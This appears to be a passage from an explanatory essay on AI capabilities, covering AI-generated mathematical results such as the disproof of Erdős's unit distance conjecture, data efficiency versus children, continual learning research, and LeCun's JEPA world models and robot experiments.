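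An episode in October 2025 seemed to support the sceptics. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had missed those papers and marked the problems as open because he knew of no solution.

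Models have improved fastest on problems whose answers someone already knows. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But those errors can explain only part of the rise.

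Open problems are a better test of originality, because there is no known answer for a model to have learned. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose the 68 problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open on Bloom's site. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300, 72 hours and no internet access. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent). The test measures more than mathematical insight, since a model could have the right idea and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

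The low score came to understate what AI could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. OpenAI had solved many of them at once, using an unreleased model and working without Epoch's limits.

### How far anyone has checked the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published those solutions on 6 October in a release of 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. If each family counts as one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent, but a family may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out minor successes. The average result took about as much computing power as three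 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one came with a Lean check.

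About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers depend on the written argument, which may be very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors.

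Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

It can also be hard to tell how much of a result is new. In August OpenAI announced ten advances by Astra, and Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In September an OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, accused the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Thezvi reports that Claude and Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, but a mathematician's involvement makes it harder to tell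 what the model contributed.

### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

A result from May 2026 is the best one to examine closely, because nine leading mathematicians checked it, simplified it and explained where its ideas came from. It concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more, especially if the unit is chosen well.

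Take a grid of 100 by 100 points. If the unit is one grid step, a point well inside the grid has four partners. If the unit is √5 steps, the length of a knight's move in chess, it has eight, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the knight can go in eight directions. Some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways, which gives still more directions:

| Unit in grid steps | Its square as a sum of two squares | Directions | Pairs among the 10,000 points |
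|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1² + 0² | 4 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 1² + 2² | 8 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 | 72,144 |
| √1105 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 | 98,176 |

The gain gets smaller because longer units extend past the edge of the grid more often. With the best unit for each size of grid, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does essentially better.

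OpenAI's model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows. The conjecture ruled out any such δ, however small. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. This gain is negligible for any number of points that somebody could draw, since the average number of partners doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹.

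The proof starts from the grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, a prime such as 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i), and each new prime of this kind doubles the number of directions in the table. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, whereas the model's proof uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, where each number takes a longer list of whole numbers to describe. One prime can split into very many factors in such a system, which produces many more directions. The resulting points form a regular pattern in many-dimensional space, and flattening the pattern onto a plane keeps the unit distances.

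### Whether "interpolation" still describes it

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients of the model's proof to earlier work. Number theorists had long known how to construct the infinite sequences of number systems that the proof needs, and others had used them to design error-correcting codes. A step that produces many numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did studying the model's proof.

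The result combines known ideas, so in a loose sense it lies "between" existing papers, but so does most mathematics by people. If we use "between" loosely enough to include this proof, it doesn't describe a limit that separates machines from mathematicians.

In the stricter sense, interpolation means giving an answer close to those for similar examples, and the proof does not do this. Most researchers who had written about the conjecture thought it was true. The nearest known cases were also misleading. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to switch to one larger number system and take more and more points from it. The growth is then the same as before, whichever system one chooses, so there is no sign in the calculation that changing systems could help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using ever larger systems, but he found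 the idea daunting because it takes a lot of time and often fails.

The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from existing knowledge. Imagine giving an expert a list of hints, written in as few bits as possible, until she can reconstruct the proof. If the list has k bits and she then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because somebody without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. Ten bits mean about a thousand lists, and 40 bits about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to replace the Gaussian integers by something similar, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. He guesses that the 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer one, because it brought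 in several surprising ideas.

He had first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to require a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer getting lucky after trying many things. Arul Shankar read a record of the model's reasoning and saw more than luck in it. The model had gone quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked out the crucial one quite methodically. Shankar thinks current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

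People did a small but useful part of the work by choosing the problem, checking the proof and improving its presentation. Experts could also learn from the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three other mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture by Erdős.

Wood warns that one success is not enough to judge how often models claim proofs that are wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that in the same month, Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each.

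Results from 2026 contradict the claim that trained networks cannot discover anything new, at least in mathematics. These results apparently required no new kind of learning, because OpenAI describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Building a new theory may be harder. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, notes that well-known problems in his field, algebraic geometry, usually need new theory more than a clever argument. AI had barely affected that field when he wrote, though he did not expect this to last. Gowers expects that models will soon produce solutions that nobody can dismiss as easy in hindsight.

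### How much data people and models need

Children learn to talk from far less language than an LLM reads. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page by a computer scientist and parent of two, calculates a deliberately high estimate of what a child hears by the age of four:

100 words a minute × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years ≈ 105 million words

The real number is probably 10 to 100 times smaller. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network behind R1-Zero, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens, that is about 11 trillion words, or 100,000 times the child's maximum. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

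The page concludes that LLMs can't lead to AGI, since a system that learns badly lacks an important part of intelligence. It goes too far in adding that the LLM approach is incompatible with learning language from only millions of tokens. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained language models on at most 100 million words, and the best of these models outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests of grammar and understanding. The small models could not write programs or discuss chemistry, but neither can a four-year-old. Much of a frontier model's training text goes towards knowledge that no single person has.

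Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the ImageNet network of 2012 and co-founded OpenAI, thinks the deeper problem is that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as he told Patel in November 2025. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then create more. That would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test and still make silly mistakes at work.

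The usual reply, which Karpathy made with his zebra example, is that evolution has already prepared the brain, while a network has to get its preparation from training. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous former Google Brain researcher, adds that inductive bias and learned knowledge are hard to tell apart. If a network happened to start with the exact parameters of a trained one, it would have the same abilities without having learned anything.

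But the genome, at about 700 megabytes by the estimate in *AI Learning Efficiency*, is too small to hold as much knowledge as a trained model, so people must inherit mostly a good way of learning. Sutskever similarly objects that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming, which they also learn reliably. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm.

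If pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, a trained model should be compared with a person by how quickly each learns a new skill. The evidence on this is mixed. Astra learned most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person when it could keep its notes and reasoning. Yet companies still buy thousands of practice tasks to train models to use spreadsheets and web browsers. In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that this spending would make little sense if models would soon learn on the job as people do, because they could then pick up such skills without practicing them first. The spending is only indirect evidence, though, because a company might still prefer to train a common skill once instead of having each copy of a model learn it at work.

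Sutskever believes that scaling up current methods will not close this gap and that AI has returned to an "age of research". He estimated that a system able to learn like a person is 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about how to build one but would not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether his approach is a new kind of training or a modest change to the existing kind.

### Why models stop learning when training ends

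Developers freeze a model's parameters partly for practical reasons. Millions of people use the same model, and if it changed with every conversation, earlier safety tests would no longer apply to it. A user could also teach it something false or harmful that would then affect everyone else.

A second reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on something new. A function with two parameters is enough to show it:

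f(x, z) = a · x + b · z

With a = 1 and b = 1, the function correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained to give 3 for (1, 0). Since z is 0 in the new example, changing b doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent changes only a, from 1 to 3. This fits the new example, but the function now gives 4 for (1, 1). Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new one alone never changes b.

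Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then taught it to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new. Developers can't retrain a language model on trillions of old tokens each time a user corrects it, so they have to guess which old material it is at risk of forgetting.

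### What Patel and Karpathy think is missing

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had tried using language models for jobs such as editing transcripts. They often did reasonably well at first but did not improve with his feedback as a human assistant would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument and could not learn to play well from even the most detailed instructions.

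Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person. Such a system could advance very quickly, because many copies could learn different jobs and share what they had learned.

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and listed continual learning among the missing abilities. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. He compared the text in a model's input to working memory, and the model's parameters to a hazy recollection of something read long ago.

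The two men discussed a calculation that shows how different these forms of memory are. Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model reads a new input, it temporarily stores about 320 kilobytes for every token, some 35 million times as much. The model can therefore use details of a document in its input very precisely, but this storage disappears when the conversation ends. Karpathy suspects that people move the day's important experiences into lasting memory during sleep, a process that language models lack.

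### Attempts to let models go on learning

Researchers have begun to build something like it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. The model then answered questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent, while training on the model's notes raised it to 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But when the model studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

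Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues addressed this forgetting later the same year in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any given text. When it learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters lowered the score by 89 per cent and taught the model no more. This fits the two-parameter example, in which changing a number that an old answer also depended on caused the damage.

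Both experiments mostly concern facts. Someone six months into a job has also learned whom to ask, which shortcuts are safe and what a good result looks like. It is much harder to test whether a model can learn such things without losing other abilities, and short lists of questions do not measure this.

A model may also not need to change its parameters, because it can keep notes, search them and reread the relevant ones. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the provider adapter preserved its reasoning, which suggests how much this can help. Patel's saxophone example is an argument against relying on notes alone, because some skills are hard to put into words. Notes might be mostly enough for work that consists mainly of reading and writing.

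These repairs still use gradient descent on neural networks, so continual learning looks more like an extension of present methods than a replacement for them. But researchers have tested the repairs on small models over short periods, and the repairs may fail when a large model has to learn from millions of users for years.

### LeCun's case about the physical world

Yann LeCun, who considers language models a dead end, left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Speaking in February 2026, he said that public internet text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as a child sees in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. His estimate for the child works out as

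16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. He adds that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

By this calculation, a child learns from about as many bytes as a model, though from far fewer words. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because somebody staring at a blank wall receives as many as somebody watching a football match. Blind children also learn to speak and to think about the world without this visual data. The calculation shows that video contains a great deal of material that text does not, but it can't establish that text is insufficient.

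LeCun's stronger argument is that an agent has to predict the consequences of its possible actions, and that LLMs cannot do this. That is hard to maintain as a general claim after the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where Astra predicted how patrols would move and planned its route accordingly. LeCun grants that LLMs are strong in fields where language supports reasoning, and his claim is more plausible for things that are hard to describe in symbols, such as how a wet towel will fold.

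### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun also rejects learning from video by training a generative model to predict the next frame pixel by pixel. Suppose a car is driving past a tree, and one pixel in the leaves is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Newer video generators avoid this blurring by producing one possible future instead of the average. His objection still applies to them in part, because they use much of their capacity to predict leaves, which do not affect the car's position.

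His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns each frame into a list of internal numbers. A second network, the predictor P, takes the numbers for the present frame x and an action a, and predicts the numbers for the next frame y. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the result:

loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

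The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves, and keep the position of the car. But it could also leave out everything by giving zero for every frame, and the predictor could then get a perfect loss by always predicting zero. Researchers prevent this collapse with additional rules, such as requiring the encoder to spread its outputs over many values.

To choose an action, a robot compares the encoded version of its goal with the predicted results of many possible sequences of movements. It carries out the first step of the best sequence, looks again and makes a new plan.

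Both parts of a JEPA are neural networks trained by gradient descent on a loss. So although LeCun rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, he doesn't reject neural networks or curve fitting, and his criticism doesn't support the view that fitted functions can never be generally intelligent.

### Results with robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The system controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and a box in 65 per cent. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using a generative video model. The robot needed pictures of the goal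 and of the steps along the way, and it was sensitive to the camera's position.

Other groups use language models to control robots. They take a model trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The company Physical Intelligence used this approach in *π0.5* (2025), whose robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. After training in about 100 homes, the system did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained there. A later model from the company, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the work it completed per hour and roughly halved its failures.

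These tests differ too much to rank the two approaches. Tidying a bedroom takes much longer than moving a cup, but Physical Intelligence also used far more robot data, much of it from human operators. LeCun's approach did well on short movements with little robot data. The success of π0.5 counts against the view that language models are useless for robots, but it does not refute LeCun's claim about text alone, because its developers added images and many recorded movements.

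In 2026 Maes, LeCun and colleagues described *LeWorldModel*, a much smaller JEPA with about 15 million parameters. It learns directly from pixels within hours on a single graphics processor. It performed well on simulated control tasks, though simulations leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun's company is now building world models for industry.

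Physical skill has the weakest results of the four abilities, and there are two plausible explanations. LeCun thinks the training objective is wrong. Robots may instead lack data, because the internet has plenty of text and pictures but very few recordings of the forces people apply with their fingers. If data are the main obstacle, the companies now paying people to film themselves handling household objects may overcome it with existing methods. If LeCun is right, a better way of learning from recordings will help more than giving existing models more of them.
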